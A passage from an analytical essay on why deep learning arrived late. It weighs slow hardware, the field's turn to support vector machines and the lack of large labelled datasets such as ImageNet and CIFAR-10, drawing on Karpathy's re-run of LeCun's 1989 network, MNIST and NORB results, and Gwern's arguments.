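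He then made a series of changes, keeping each one as he added the next, and separately tried a larger training set.

| Version of the network | Errors on 2,007 test digits | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 1989 | 102 | 5.00% |
| Re-run, 2022 | 82 | 4.09% |
| With a modern error measure | 87 | 4.38% |
| And a modern rule for adjusting weights | 72 | 3.59% |
| And training digits shifted by up to one pixel | 43 | 2.19% |
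| And dropout, with a newer type of hidden unit | 32 | 1.59% |
| Re-run with 50,000 training digits, old techniques | 54 | 2.74% |
| 50,000 training digits, modern techniques | 24 | 1.25% |

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, so the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. The test set is small, so the rise from 82 errors to 87 may well be chance, but the larger differences are probably real. Modern techniques removed about 60% of the errors, and using nearly seven times as much data removed about a third.

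Supporters of the fashion view can also argue from these results that researchers could have found better methods on the machines they had. The biggest single gain came when Karpathy shifted the digits by a pixel, which needs no new mathematics and which someone could have tried in 1989. The full set of techniques made training nearly four times as long, so the old workstation would have needed almost 12 days, which is slow but possible.

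But Karpathy knew what to try, whereas a researcher in 1989 might have had a hundred plausible ideas and no way of telling which were good. Testing them all on one workstation, at three days each, would have taken 300 days, compared with two and a half hours on the laptop. A slow computer limits both the size of a network and the number of bad ideas a researcher has time to try.

Karpathy sided with the hardware view. After the changes in the table he was running out of easy improvements, and he thought going much further would take a larger network and so a bigger computer. He concluded that computing infrastructure and software had set the upper limit on progress in deep learning for decades. He wrote that LeCun in 1989 would have recognised AlexNet's design and training method at once. Karpathy therefore gave most of the credit to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and disks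 larger, built image search and online labelling services, and wrote the software for programming GPUs, and said AlexNet's creators did the "final assembly". He could think of only one thing that might have brought AlexNet forward by ten years, which was support for the large organisations that build such shared tools.

One would expect that answer if hardware, data and technique all became available at around the same time, but it doesn't show that all this infrastructure was necessary. AlexNet used what was cheap and available in 2012, and a determined team in 2004 might have found a more expensive substitute for some of it. The re-run can't settle this either, because it tested digit recognition, for which the hardware was already good enough in 1989.

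### Why a general method may do badly at first

Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a draft for his 2019 newsletter, that slow hardware caused the research fashion. This report has so far treated the two as rival explanations.

Gwern starts from what the computer scientist Rich Sutton called the bitter lesson: as computers improve, general methods that learn from data tend to beat methods that rely on knowledge researchers have built in. Gwern points out that while computers are weak and data is scarce, researchers can nearly always do better by building in some knowledge of the problem. This helps most with the methods that will improve least later, but researchers can't see that yet because they can't run the general method at a larger scale.

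Some invented error rates show the effect.

| Computation (first row = 1) | Method with built-in knowledge | General method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 60.0% |
| 10 | 18.0% | 36.0% |
| 100 | 16.2% | 21.6% |
| 1,000 | 14.6% | 13.0% |

Anyone who compares the two methods on the machines in the first three rows will correctly choose the one on the left for those machines. Funders and students make the same choice, so the general method gets less research, improves more slowly than the table suggests, and builds up a record of failure. After that, even cheaper computing doesn't help its reputation, because nobody takes its supporters' forecasts seriously.

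Gwern also argues that with the right techniques, someone could have produced impressive demonstrations on existing supercomputers years before AlexNet, and these would have justified further investment. But researchers could only have found the techniques through many failed runs on those same supercomputers, and no one would pay for a long series of failures by a method with a bad record. Eventually computing became so cheap that a researcher with almost no funding could keep trying after repeated failures. One GPU was then enough to find the techniques and set records, and the results justified large data sets and larger networks. Progress therefore looked sudden. Gwern thinks it would have been gradual from the 1980s on if researchers had known the techniques from the start.

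He concludes that no alternative history would have avoided the delay. If Marvin Minsky hadn't published his famous criticism of perceptrons in 1969, someone else would have. Convolutions in the 1970s would have sped things up only a little, and backpropagation in the 1950s hardly at all, because there would have been so little to train. He thinks ideas were plentiful, but people aren't clever enough to pick out the good ones without running them.

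Some testimony from the first decline of neural networks supports the hardware explanation. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran asked several pioneers of the 1960s whether more funding or work would have helped. According to a comment by Gwern on the forum Hacker News, they seem to have agreed that it wouldn't have, because computers weren't powerful enough. Unlike the later prizewinners, these people had good reason to blame their funders, so their answer deserves some weight. It isn't evidence about the 1990s, when computers were far better.

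Gwern's argument fits some neural networks better than others. In the comparisons of the 1990s, the SVM was the more general method, because the convolutional network had knowledge of images built in. Even at small scale, the network performed nearly as well as the SVM on the postal digits. The argument better fits photograph recognition in the 2000s, when researchers designed image features by hand and trained an SVM to weight them.

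In *Why GOFAI failed*, Beren (2023) points out that a vast amount of neural network research failed to scale, just as symbolic AI ("good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI) did. This research included many architectures, many alternatives to backpropagation, and networks that imitate the electrical spikes of real neurons. Someone in 1995 who decided to back whatever was general and would improve with computing power would still have had to choose among dozens of candidates, most of which didn't work. This supports Gwern's claim that success required many failures. It also means that neural networks as a whole were never as promising as they look in hindsight.

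### What would prove Gwern wrong

Several kinds of evidence would count against the strong claim that no alternative history avoids the trap. One would be a record of the decisive techniques working in small experiments that needed little computing power. That would suggest the field lacked persistence or enough researchers, rather than computing power. Karpathy's results partly support this, since dropout and training on shifted images both helped even a tiny network. But he also noted that other modern techniques, such as connections that skip over layers, only start to matter in much larger networks.

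In the invented table, the general method is behind in the first three rows but improving much faster, so anyone who plotted the figures could have predicted that it would take the lead. If a graph of published results from the 1990s showed neural networks catching up with their rivals in this way, it would also be evidence that people could have escaped the trap by extrapolating. Gwern says that he can't remember any such graph, and he asks which one he should have believed.

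The most direct refutation would be evidence that enough computing power existed and that people kept it from neural networks for bad reasons. Gwern himself supplies some of this evidence in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, where he writes that the supercomputers of 1999 could have shown far more impressive intelligence than they did, and that "no one was trying". Their owners would never have let neural network researchers tie one up for years. The roboticist Hans Moravec had similarly said in 1998 that powerful machines would go to physics simulations and that AI would have to wait until the power became affordable. IBM, meanwhile, reportedly spent more than $5 million on the final version of its chess computer, Deep Blue.

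So the computers existed, and the shortage was partly the result of decisions about who could use them. The hardware date, H, therefore also depends on the budget. If the price of computing halves every two years, a grant 32 times as large buys the same computation ten years earlier. A job that a $2,000 machine can do in 2012 would have cost $64,000 in 2002, which is a lot for a graduate student but not for a national laboratory. Gwern can reply that the owners were right to refuse, since no one could show them in advance that neural networks would be worth the computer time. But then the obstacle was a judgement about neural networks, which people can make well or badly.

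### Whether neglect was a separate cause

Suppose Gwern is right that slow computers made neural networks perform badly, that the bad results drove researchers away, and that the techniques came late because so few researchers were left to look for them. The fashion view and the hardware view would then describe the same events, and listing neglect as a separate cause would count the same delay twice. There might not even have been any neglect, because if slow computers hid the method's prospects, the researchers who stayed away were judging sensibly from misleading evidence.

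Even if slow hardware caused the delay, more effort might still have shortened it. A funder in 1995 who ignored the poor results and paid for ten more laboratories would not have made computers any faster, but might have led researchers to the techniques years earlier. To rule this out, Gwern would also have to argue that the extra laboratories would have had too little computing power to find much. That depends on how many runs the techniques required and how much computing each run needed, and he gives no figure for either.

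The timing is also a problem for Gwern's argument. Computers became faster every year, so if their slowness was enough to put people off neural networks, the method should have been least popular in the 1980s. Yet the first NIPS conference was held that decade, and interest shifted away only in the late 1990s, when computers were many times faster. Gwern's best answer is that a method's standing depends on its competitors, and that the SVM, which got more out of a slow computer, only arrived in the 1990s. That is plausible, but it means that slow hardware did not cause the turn away from neural networks by itself, and that whether the turn was a mistake depends on how good the case for the SVM was.

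## The case that turning to support vector machines was reasonable

For a researcher in 2000 with 3,000 labelled examples, one workstation and a few months to build a working classifier, an SVM was a sensible choice. Training an SVM twice on the same data gave the same result, so if the error rate fell after she changed the features, she could rule out luck in the training. With a neural network, the improvement might have come from better random starting weights, and she would have had to train several networks with each set of features to find out.

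An SVM also had fewer settings to choose. With a Gaussian kernel, a researcher had to choose the kernel's width and the penalty C, and trying every combination of ten values for each takes 100 runs. For a network, she had to choose the number of layers, the units in each layer, the size of the starting weights, how fast to adjust them and several other things. Ten such settings with only three values each make 59,049 combinations. This comparison slightly understates the choices an SVM required, because she also had to choose the type of kernel, which Burges called "a very big rug under which to sweep parameters".

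SVMs had a good record too. Burges's 1998 tutorial lists experiments on handwritten digits, speaker identification, face detection, sorting texts by topic and detecting charmed quarks, and in most of them the SVM matched or clearly beat its competitors. Weston, in *Support Vector Machine (and Statistical Learning Theory) Tutorial*, adds bioinformatics. Both men worked on SVMs, so their lists may leave out some failures. But LeCun, who had no reason to favour SVMs, admitted that deep networks did badly when they had few labels to learn from. In his 2008 slides, *Deep Learning*, he says that a convolutional network trained only on labelled images got 20% right on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, with 30 training images per class.

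The drawbacks of SVMs mattered little on datasets of a few thousand examples. Burges admitted that SVMs could be "abysmally slow" at classifying new examples, and that nobody knew how to train one with millions of support vectors. A researcher with 3,000 examples could never have that many support vectors, and could usually tolerate the slow classification.

### What the bounds promised

A classifier that makes no mistakes on its training data may have memorised them. A generalisation bound limits how much worse it can do on new data. The best-known bound uses the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which measures how flexible a family of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points, h, that the family can divide into two classes in every possible way. Straight lines can do this for three points in a plane, but not for any four, so their VC dimension is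 3.

If a family has VC dimension h and there are n training examples, then with probability 1 − η

true error ≤ training error + √[(h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln(η/4)) / n].

This holds for any kind of data, as long as the training examples and the new ones come independently from the same source. It also suggests choosing the family with the smallest h when several fit the training data equally well.

The guarantee is weak, however. With 10,000 examples, h = 100 and η = 0.05, the square root is 0.25, so a classifier that makes no errors in training might get a quarter of new examples wrong. With h = 1,000 the figure is 63%, which is worse than the 50% error rate of guessing at random between two classes. Reducing it to 1% with h = 100 would take about 13.6 million examples, but SVMs trained on a few tens of thousands were already getting only about 1% of digits wrong.

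The bound might not apply to the SVMs that people used in practice. A Gaussian kernel can have bumps so narrow that each training example gets its own, which lets the SVM fit any labels and makes its VC dimension infinite. The usual reply was that a wide margin keeps the SVM from using all this flexibility. Burges proved something similar for a related classifier, but his theorem doesn't cover SVMs. The related classifier counts any point inside the margin, or outside a ball around the data, as correct, while an SVM has to classify those points too. If the ball has diameter D and the margin is M, the related classifier's VC dimension is at most D²/M², rounded up, plus 1. A ball of diameter 10 and a margin of 2 give a bound of 26, even in 10¹⁶ dimensions.

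Schölkopf, Burges and Vapnik (1996), in *Incorporating invariances in support vector learning machines*, wrote that SVMs generalise well by minimising a bound on the expected test error. Two years later, Burges wrote that the original argument for this was flawed because it treated the family of classifiers as fixed in advance, when the family depended on the data. Other theorems allowed for this dependence, but their bounds were even looser. He concluded that no existing theory guaranteed that an SVM would be accurate on a given problem.

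The bound based on the margin was still useful for tuning. Burges trained SVMs on 10,000 digits with different kernel widths, tested them on 60,000 more, and compared the measured error with the bound. The bound was about 100 times too high, but it was lowest at the same width as the measured error. When he repeated this for the digits 2 to 9, the squared width σ² that minimised the bound was within a factor of two of the best value. The result for the digit 1 was inconclusive. The bound based on counting support vectors was tighter, but it had no minimum in the range he tried, and he said he had yet to find a use for it.

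The theory offered a rough guide to choosing settings and a plausible reason why wide margins help. Anyone who chose SVMs because they thought the theory guaranteed low error had misunderstood it. The VC bound also wasn't specific to SVMs. Burges's first example of a learning machine, as the theory defines one, was a neural network with a fixed architecture.

### Handwritten digits

By 2003 researchers had tried both methods many times on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits. That year Simard, Steinkraus and Platt compared their own results with earlier ones in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*. The main figures are below. LeNet-5 is the convolutional network LeCun's group described in 1998, and the ordinary network has no convolutions.

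| Method | Distorted copies added to the training data | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | None | 1.6% |
| SVM | Affine or none (sources differ) | 1.4% |
| Ordinary network | Affine | 1.1% |
| LeNet-5 | Affine | 0.8% |
| Ordinary network | Elastic | 0.7% |
| Virtual SVM | Affine | 0.6% |
| Simard and colleagues' convolutional network | Affine | 0.6% |
| Simard and colleagues' convolutional network | Elastic | 0.4% |

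An affine distortion shifts, rotates, stretches or slants the whole digit. An elastic distortion moves each pixel by a random amount, then smooths the movements so that neighbouring pixels move together, which makes the strokes wobble as if drawn by an unsteady hand. A distorted 7 is still a 7, so every copy is a new labelled example that nobody has to collect.

Schölkopf and colleagues introduced the virtual SVM in a 1996 paper. Training an SVM on distorted copies of every digit would have been very slow. Because only the support vectors determine the boundary, the researchers trained an SVM, distorted only its support vectors, and trained again. If 5,000 of the 60,000 digits were support vectors, shifting each of them in four directions would give a second training set of 25,000 digits, including the originals, compared with 300,000 if every digit were shifted.

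Much of the gap in the table between the convolutional network's 0.4% error rate and the plain SVM's 1.4% comes from the training data. Simard and colleagues list the plain SVM as trained with affine distortions, but LeCun lists the same 1.4% under undistorted digits. If LeCun is right, the plain SVM did slightly better than an ordinary network trained on the same data. With affine distortions, the best SVM and the best convolutional network tied at 0.6%. The convolutional network did better only with elastic distortions, which nobody in the table had tried on an SVM. Even then, it made 40 errors on the test digits against the best SVM's 60, and if the errors are independent, two equally good methods would differ by that much about one time in twenty.

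Later results suggest that convolutional networks' lead over SVMs on handwritten digits was real. LeCun's slides list an error rate of 0.67% for a 2007 SVM trained on distorted digits, compared with 0.40% for convolutional networks. But a researcher in 2000 knew only that LeNet-5 had beaten the plain SVM, and in 2002 a virtual SVM took the record. The evidence on digits would have justified choosing either method, but it gave her no grounds for saying that neural networks didn't work.

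### Fifty green toys

Digits are flat, centred and simple. In *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting*, LeCun, Huang and Bottou (2004) built a harder test, a data set called NORB. It used 50 toys, ten each of animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars, all painted the same green so that only their shape could identify them. They photographed each toy on a turntable with two cameras, from 18 or more directions, at nine heights and under six kinds of lighting. Half the toys were for training and the other half for testing, so a classifier had to recognise a truck it had never seen.

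The easiest version had 24,300 training pairs of images, with each toy centred on a plain background.

| Method | Input | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Both cameras, 96 × 96 pixels | 30.2% |
| Nearest stored example | Both cameras, 96 × 96 pixels | 18.4% |
| SVM | Both cameras, 96 × 96 pixels | Training didn't finish |
| SVM | Both cameras, reduced to 95 numbers | 13.3% |
| SVM | One camera, 32 × 32 pixels | 12.6% |
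| Convolutional network | Both cameras, 96 × 96 pixels | 6.6% |

The SVM failed on the full images after several days, although LeCun and colleagues used one of the fastest programs available. Convexity rules out false low points, but it doesn't limit training time. The size of an SVM's optimisation problem grows with the square of the number of examples. The harder versions of NORB, with moved and resized toys, had ten to twelve times as many examples, which would have made the problem 100 to 144 times as large, so the team didn't try an SVM on them. The convolutional network's error rate was 7.1% when the toys moved around on a plain background, 10.6% on textured backgrounds and 16.7% among clutter.

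This was much better evidence for convolutional networks than the digits were, but it had weaknesses. LeCun had spent fifteen years on convolutional networks, so his team may have been better at using them than SVMs. The best SVM was also given only small images from a single camera. This probably doesn't fully explain the network's lead, since the SVM with 13.3% errors had information from both cameras. Finally, the 24,300 image pairs in the test set show only 25 toys, so each toy makes up 4% of the score, and the network's lead of six percentage points is equivalent to the images of one and a half toys.

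However, the easy version favoured the SVM. Its bumps work like stored templates, which suited this test because the lighting was the same in training and testing and every toy was centred and of standard size. LeCun's slides also report later results on a larger version, where the SVM had an error rate of 43.3% and the convolutional network 7.8%. Careless tuning or one awkward toy is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

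### Black magic

Few people used convolutional networks, even though they did this well on images. Simard and colleagues wrote in 2003 that research had slowed because training was "perceived to require arcane black magic". They also thought engineers avoided convolutional networks because the networks were hard to program.

Some of the difficulty was real. In the earlier example of a two-pixel filter on a row of six pixels, each end pixel feeds one hidden unit, while the other four feed two each. The usual program calculates a pixel's error signal by collecting it from every unit the pixel feeds, so it needs special cases at the ends, and many more in two dimensions. Simard and colleagues instead went through the hidden units, each of which always has two pixels below it, and added each unit's share of the error to those two pixels. This can make that step up to 50% slower, but it needs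 no special cases.

Bugs also made neural networks hard to judge. A network with a mistake in its code often still learns something, so a student might see a 5% error rate and blame the method. Simard and colleagues recommended an automatic check that changes each input slightly and compares the effect on the output with the derivative the program calculated.

They also left out most of the tricks experts had been using, including momentum, weight decay and separate learning rates for different layers. They had tried the tricks and found that they didn't help. Their explanation was that some dated from a time when computers were too slow to train networks without them. Computers were now about 30 times as fast as when LeNet was tested, so training could include hundreds of passes through the data. On this account, the black magic was partly a result of slow hardware, and what remained of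 it by 2003 was partly reputation. The organisers of the NIPS conference had already noticed that reputation in 2000.

Simard and colleagues published an easy method for using neural networks, but most vision researchers still waited until 2012 to take them up. That suggests the obstacle was reputation rather than difficulty. But Simard and colleagues had shown only that their recipe worked on digits, and they recommended it for documents, so researchers who wanted to recognise objects in photographs could reasonably have doubted that it would work for them. The recipe may also have seemed less simple to a student starting from nothing than to Simard, who had published with LeCun in the early 1990s.

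### Which method is better depends on the test

*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) argues that there is no neutral way to rank "model-types", its term for families such as neural networks and SVMs. Each does well under some conditions, and its supporters tend to think those conditions are the ones that matter. Suppose an SVM's error rate is 10% with 1,000 training examples and 6% with 100,000, while a neural network's is 15% and 3%. Someone who expects data to stay scarce will prefer the SVM, and someone who expects to collect more will prefer the network, even if they both accept these figures.

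Dotan and Milli's main example is AlexNet. DanNet's earlier wins had much less effect, so winning a contest can't by itself explain why researchers changed their minds. ImageNet was far larger than earlier image collections, and Dotan and Milli argue that researchers who accepted it as the decisive test also accepted that methods should be compared using plenty of data and computing power. They add that this choice has political drawbacks, since it favours rich companies and encourages the collection of personal data.

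By the same reasoning, a researcher in 2000 who valued repeatable results, a theory she could study and good performance on small data sets was reasonable to choose an SVM. Her criteria weren't mistaken just because the field later adopted others. But a sensible preference can turn into a fashion. Once most people in a field use SVMs, they may come to expect convexity of any respectable method and reject neural networks however few errors they make.

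I would not go as far as saying that nobody could have been wrong. Once people agree on a goal, such as recognising objects in photographs with as few errors as possible, there is a right answer about which method is better. The criteria also don't always favour the expected side. Dotan and Milli say that neural networks need more data and computing power than other methods, which is usually true of small problems, but on NORB it was the SVM that needed too much computing.

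### Shuffling the pixels

Burges mentions a test that helps to decide where the preference for SVMs was justified. Suppose someone rearranges the pixels of every image in the same random order. An SVM with one of the usual kernels gives exactly the same results, because distances and dot products don't depend on the order of the pixels. Burges calls the rearrangement "an act of vandalism" that would leave the best neural networks severely handicapped, since they rely on which pixels are neighbours.

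In many kinds of data, the order of the inputs carries no information. A table of blood test results means the same if its columns are rearranged, and so does a list of how often each word occurs in a document. A convolutional network has no advantage on such data, and an ordinary network did about as well as an SVM even on MNIST. Much of machine learning in 2000 involved a few thousand examples of this kind, and the SVM's convenience was a good enough reason to choose it for that work.

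The case is weaker for images. LeNet-5's results on digits had shown by 1998 that using the layout of the pixels improved accuracy, though the virtual SVM soon matched them by another method. From 2004, the NORB results clearly favoured convolutional networks for recognising objects seen from many angles. A vision researcher who kept feeding raw pixels to a Gaussian SVM after that was ignoring good evidence.

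Most vision researchers, though, gave their SVMs hand-designed features, which NORB didn't test. In real photographs, these SVMs could also use colour and texture, which LeCun and colleagues had deliberately painted over. Showing that these researchers were wrong would have taken a large collection of real photographs. LeCun and colleagues themselves attributed the scarcity of work on recognising objects by shape largely to the lack of a big enough data set.

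## The case that large labelled datasets were missing

A network that learns its own features has to learn them from examples. According to the data view, deep learning could not have succeeded much before 2012 because researchers had too few labelled photographs. The Computer History Museum's *AI and Play, Part 2* says that neural networks do much better than simpler methods when there is plenty of data, which the web and online labelling provided.

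*Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Understanding AI's history of AlexNet's origins, argues that even if LeCun had somehow built a big enough supercomputer in the early 1990s, he would not have had enough images to train a network the size of AlexNet, and collecting them would have been extremely expensive. AlexNet had 60 million weights, compared with 60,000 in LeCun's 1998 network.

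### Too few photographs for 60 million weights

The table compares AlexNet's size with the main collections of labelled photographs. PASCAL VOC was an annual object recognition competition, and its row describes the 2007 edition.

| Collection | Year | Images | Categories | AlexNet's weights per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 2004 | about 9,000 | 101 | 6,700 |
| PASCAL VOC | 2007 | about 10,000 | 20 | 6,000 |
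| CIFAR-10 | 2009 | 60,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet, complete | 2009 | about 14 million | about 22,000 | 4 |
| ImageNet, competition set | 2010 | about 1.46 million | 1,000 | 41 |

CIFAR-10's images measure only 32 by 32 pixels, so the dataset was even smaller than its row in the table suggests. ImageNet images have roughly 100 times as many pixels each, according to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

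A network overfits when it learns coincidences in its training examples instead of what distinguishes the categories. Suppose a network can detect a million features that have nothing to do with the categories, and each appears in a random half of all photographs. It trains on five photographs of beavers and five of crabs. The chance that a given feature appears in every beaver photograph and no crab photograph is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so nearly a thousand useless features separate the two animals perfectly. With twenty photographs of each, the chance is 1 in 2⁴⁰, and probably none of the million does. A real network can also combine features, and the more weights it has, the more coincidental combinations it can find. Distorted copies of the training images, which helped so much with digits, are of limited help here, because shifting a photograph of one chair doesn't show the network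 what other chairs look like.

Convolutional networks did badly on Caltech-101. LeCun's network scored 20% after training on about 3,000 images, while SVMs with hand-designed features did far better. Those features already reflected their designers' knowledge of images, so the SVMs only had to learn from the 3,000 images how to weight them.

Learning the filters may not even have helped much on a dataset as small as Caltech-101. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) cites 2009 work by other researchers in which small convolutional networks with random filters succeeded on Caltech-101. Random filters did poorly in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. One explanation the paper offers is that ImageNet is large enough to train AlexNet's filters without too much overfitting. If so, a vision researcher who saw little benefit from learned features on Caltech-101 would have read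 the results correctly, but the dataset was too small to show the benefit.

Counting weights exaggerates the problem, though. Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of the machine learning researchers interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), called it an elementary mistake to judge how well a model will generalise by counting its parameters. AlexNet had about forty weights per photograph and still worked. Finding out how many photographs it needed requires training it on fewer.

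*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* includes such an experiment. It trained AlexNet-like networks on the 1,000 competition categories, with from one photograph per category to the full 1,300 or so. Accuracy here is how often the network's single best guess was right, so chance is 0.1%.

| Training photographs per category | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% |
| 2 | 4.4% |
| 5 to 100 | Chance |
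| Up to 1,300 | 55.2% |

This is weaker evidence for the data view than it first seems, even though 100 photographs in each of 1,000 categories is already more than Caltech-101, PASCAL VOC or CIFAR-10 contained. The networks in the middle range failed because training did not converge. A lack of information can't explain that, since a hundred photographs hold at least as much as one. Someone who adjusted the starting weights or the learning rate might have got much further with the same photographs. Near the top of the range, additional photographs raised accuracy only from 54.1% to 55.2%, so AlexNet could probably have managed with somewhat fewer than it had.

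Neither result shows how large a dataset must be for a convolutional network to overtake an SVM with hand-designed features, which is the number that matters most for the history. It is also unclear what kind of dataset would have been cheapest. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) notes that experiments with parts of ImageNet have given conflicting results on whether the number of categories or the number of photographs in each matters more.

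### Checking 14 million photographs

Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, had made the Caltech-101 image dataset during her doctorate. She found candidate pictures with Google's image search and spent a few months checking them herself. Her algorithms worked better with the larger collection, and other researchers began using it to compare their methods. Hsu dates Li's plan for a much bigger dataset to 2006. In January 2007 she started a job at Princeton and began work on it.

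She got a sense of the scale from the vision scientist Irving Biederman's estimate that an average person recognises about 30,000 kinds of object. She took her categories from WordNet, a database of about 140,000 English words, keeping only the nouns for things one can see and count, about 22,000 in all. Her team then entered each noun and its synonyms into several search engines and downloaded the results.

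Pictures were easier to find than to label accurately. Groups at MIT and New York University had collected 80 million small images in the same way for a dataset called Tiny Images, but they labelled each image only with the search term that had found it. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) calls these labels very unreliable. To give ImageNet more reliable labels, people had to look at every picture.

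Li planned to hire dozens of undergraduates to label the images, but she and her student Jia Deng worked out that this would take more than 18 years. Then she heard about Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can pay people around the world to do small tasks, and the job took about two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million images in the final collection, for a total of at least 42 million judgements.

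Some of Li's colleagues thought this was a waste of effort. In 2007 a mentor told her she had "taken this idea way too far", and many doubted that the algorithms of the day could benefit from so many images. Li has since said that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data". Her memories are open to the same suspicion as those of the neural network pioneers, because she also turned out to be right. But the conference that accepted her paper in 2009 made it a poster instead of a talk, which suggests that its organisers did not think it very important.

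### Three competitions

Li turned part of the collection into an annual competition to attract attention. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) reports that the 2010 competition had 1,261,406 training images, plus another 200 per category for validation and testing. Programs named five categories for each image and were usually scored on top-5 error, the share of images for which none of the five was right.

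Eleven teams entered the ImageNet competition in 2010. The winner used SVMs, and Li thought it only slightly better than the best work elsewhere. Fewer teams entered in 2011, and another SVM won with barely any improvement. Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was too difficult for most algorithms. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* gives AlexNet's top-5 error in 2012 as 16.4%. Understanding AI rounds AlexNet's accuracy to 85% and puts it ten points above the 2011 winner's. This implies an error rate of about 25% for the 2011 winner and a little more for the 2010 winner.

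ImageNet's photographs were available from 2009 and its competition set from 2010, but for two years they produced only small improvements because nobody entered a deep neural network. Labelled data was therefore not the last thing missing. According to Hsu, Ilya Sutskever believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, and in 2011 he persuaded Alex Krizhevsky to train one on ImageNet. Krizhevsky already had a program for training convolutional networks on graphics chips. He extended it to use two chips and spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom. If he or someone like him had started when the competition set came out, the same year of work might have produced AlexNet in 2011. Lack of interest in neural networks may have delayed deep learning by a year at this stage, which is small compared with the 23-year lag.

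### Training material and test

ImageNet supplied the photographs that AlexNet learned from, which affected when neural networks could work. It also supplied a test that sceptics would accept, which affected when the field accepted neural networks.

Researchers had used shared datasets as benchmarks since the 1980s, as Hardt and Recht point out, but results on ImageNet were unusually hard to dismiss. The organisers kept the test labels secret and limited how often teams could submit to the scoring server, so nobody could adjust a program until it happened to fit the test. The competitors also ran their own methods, whereas LeCun's team had run both the network and the SVM on NORB. SVM specialists had been trying to win the ImageNet competition for two years.

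According to Hsu, some of the experienced vision researchers who heard Krizhevsky present AlexNet's results in Florence in October 2012 were unconvinced. LeCun, who was also in the audience, stood up and called AlexNet proof. In the interviews that Goldblum and colleagues collected, Wilson says that there was a stigma around deep learning and that the field might have taken many more years to accept it without benchmarks such as ImageNet. That is one researcher's opinion, but the weak response to DanNet is consistent with it.

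A test can be convincing with far fewer than a million photographs. On 10,000 test images, chance would typically move an error rate of 25% by less than half a percentage point, so a lead of ten points would be unmistakable. PASCAL VOC was large enough to show such a lead, and vision researchers already respected it. But AlexNet needed a large set of training photographs to become good enough to take that lead. A small test could have persuaded researchers earlier, but only if some large collection, not necessarily a famous one, had existed to train on.

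### Old algorithms and new datasets

The physicist and computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross thinks the pattern is much more general. In Edge's *What Do You Consider the Most Interesting Recent [Scientific] News?* (2016), he compared the ages of the algorithm and the dataset behind each of six well-publicised advances in AI.

| Advance | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
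| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, nearly matches people at classifying objects, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's software learns to play Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

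He suggests that useful algorithms often lie unused in the literature until someone builds the right dataset, and that prioritizing datasets might speed up breakthroughs tenfold.

The table supports this much less than it seems to. Suppose a field releases a bigger dataset every five years and everyone switches to the newest. If faster chips alone cause a breakthrough at some random moment, the dataset it uses will be two and a half years old on average, which is almost exactly Wissner-Gross's figure. Breakthroughs would therefore tend to use recent datasets whether or not data was the obstacle.

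He also dates algorithms and datasets differently. For GoogLeNet, he dates the algorithm from the original convolutional network of 1989 but the data from the particular set of photographs it trained on. If he had dated the algorithm from AlexNet, it would have been two years old and the dataset four. Someone who preferred the opposite conclusion could date the data from the first collection of labelled object photographs and the algorithm from its latest improvement.

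The choice of cases is another problem. Wissner-Gross started from successes, so datasets that existed long before a good enough method were unlikely to appear. One of them is Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations recorded in 1990–91. Microsoft Research's *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* reports that software matched professional transcribers on it, but only some 25 years later. Some of the six successes also had other obvious causes. Deep Blue had 700,000 grandmaster games, but it also had very expensive hardware, and its algorithm would have been just as old if the delay had been due to hardware rather than data.

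### A small dataset at a summer school

If data was the obstacle, the missing datasets didn't always need millions of images. CIFAR-10 has 60,000, divided equally among ten categories such as frogs and trucks. It is named after the Canadian institute that funded Hinton's programme, and *How small is big enough?* (Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez, 2025) traces it to the programme's summer school in 2008. Graduate students did most of the labelling there, supervised by Hinton, Krizhevsky and Vinod Nair. They picked out correctly labelled pictures from a collection called Tiny Images.

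Souza and colleagues argue that a dataset as small as CIFAR-10 was valuable because researchers could try out designs on an ordinary computer and then move the good ones to ImageNet. ImageNet's competition set has about 24 times as many training images as CIFAR-10 and 100 times as many pixels in each, so one pass through it covers about 2,400 times as many pixels. A researcher with one graphics chip could therefore test many ideas on CIFAR-10 in the time a single ImageNet run would take. Krizhevsky followed this path, writing his program for CIFAR-10 before extending it for AlexNet.

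Their statistical evidence is less helpful. They analysed citations to 28,393 papers that used open labelled datasets between 2010 and 2022. *Impact of the CIFAR Datasets on the development of deep learning*, Sacchetti's summary of a talk by Geuna, reports that CIFAR-10 attracted on average more than twice as many citations as other datasets in the early years. In a survey, 76% of respondents considered the CIFAR datasets important for the field. But the respondents had used CIFAR-10, and Geuna is a fellow of the institute that gave the dataset its name. The papers may also have attracted citations because strong groups wrote them rather than because of the images. Since the analysis starts in 2010, it can't show what would have happened if someone had made CIFAR-10 in 2002.

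That seems a fair question, because making the dataset took only some students, pictures from the web and a reason to do it.

### Could someone have built ImageNet by 2003?

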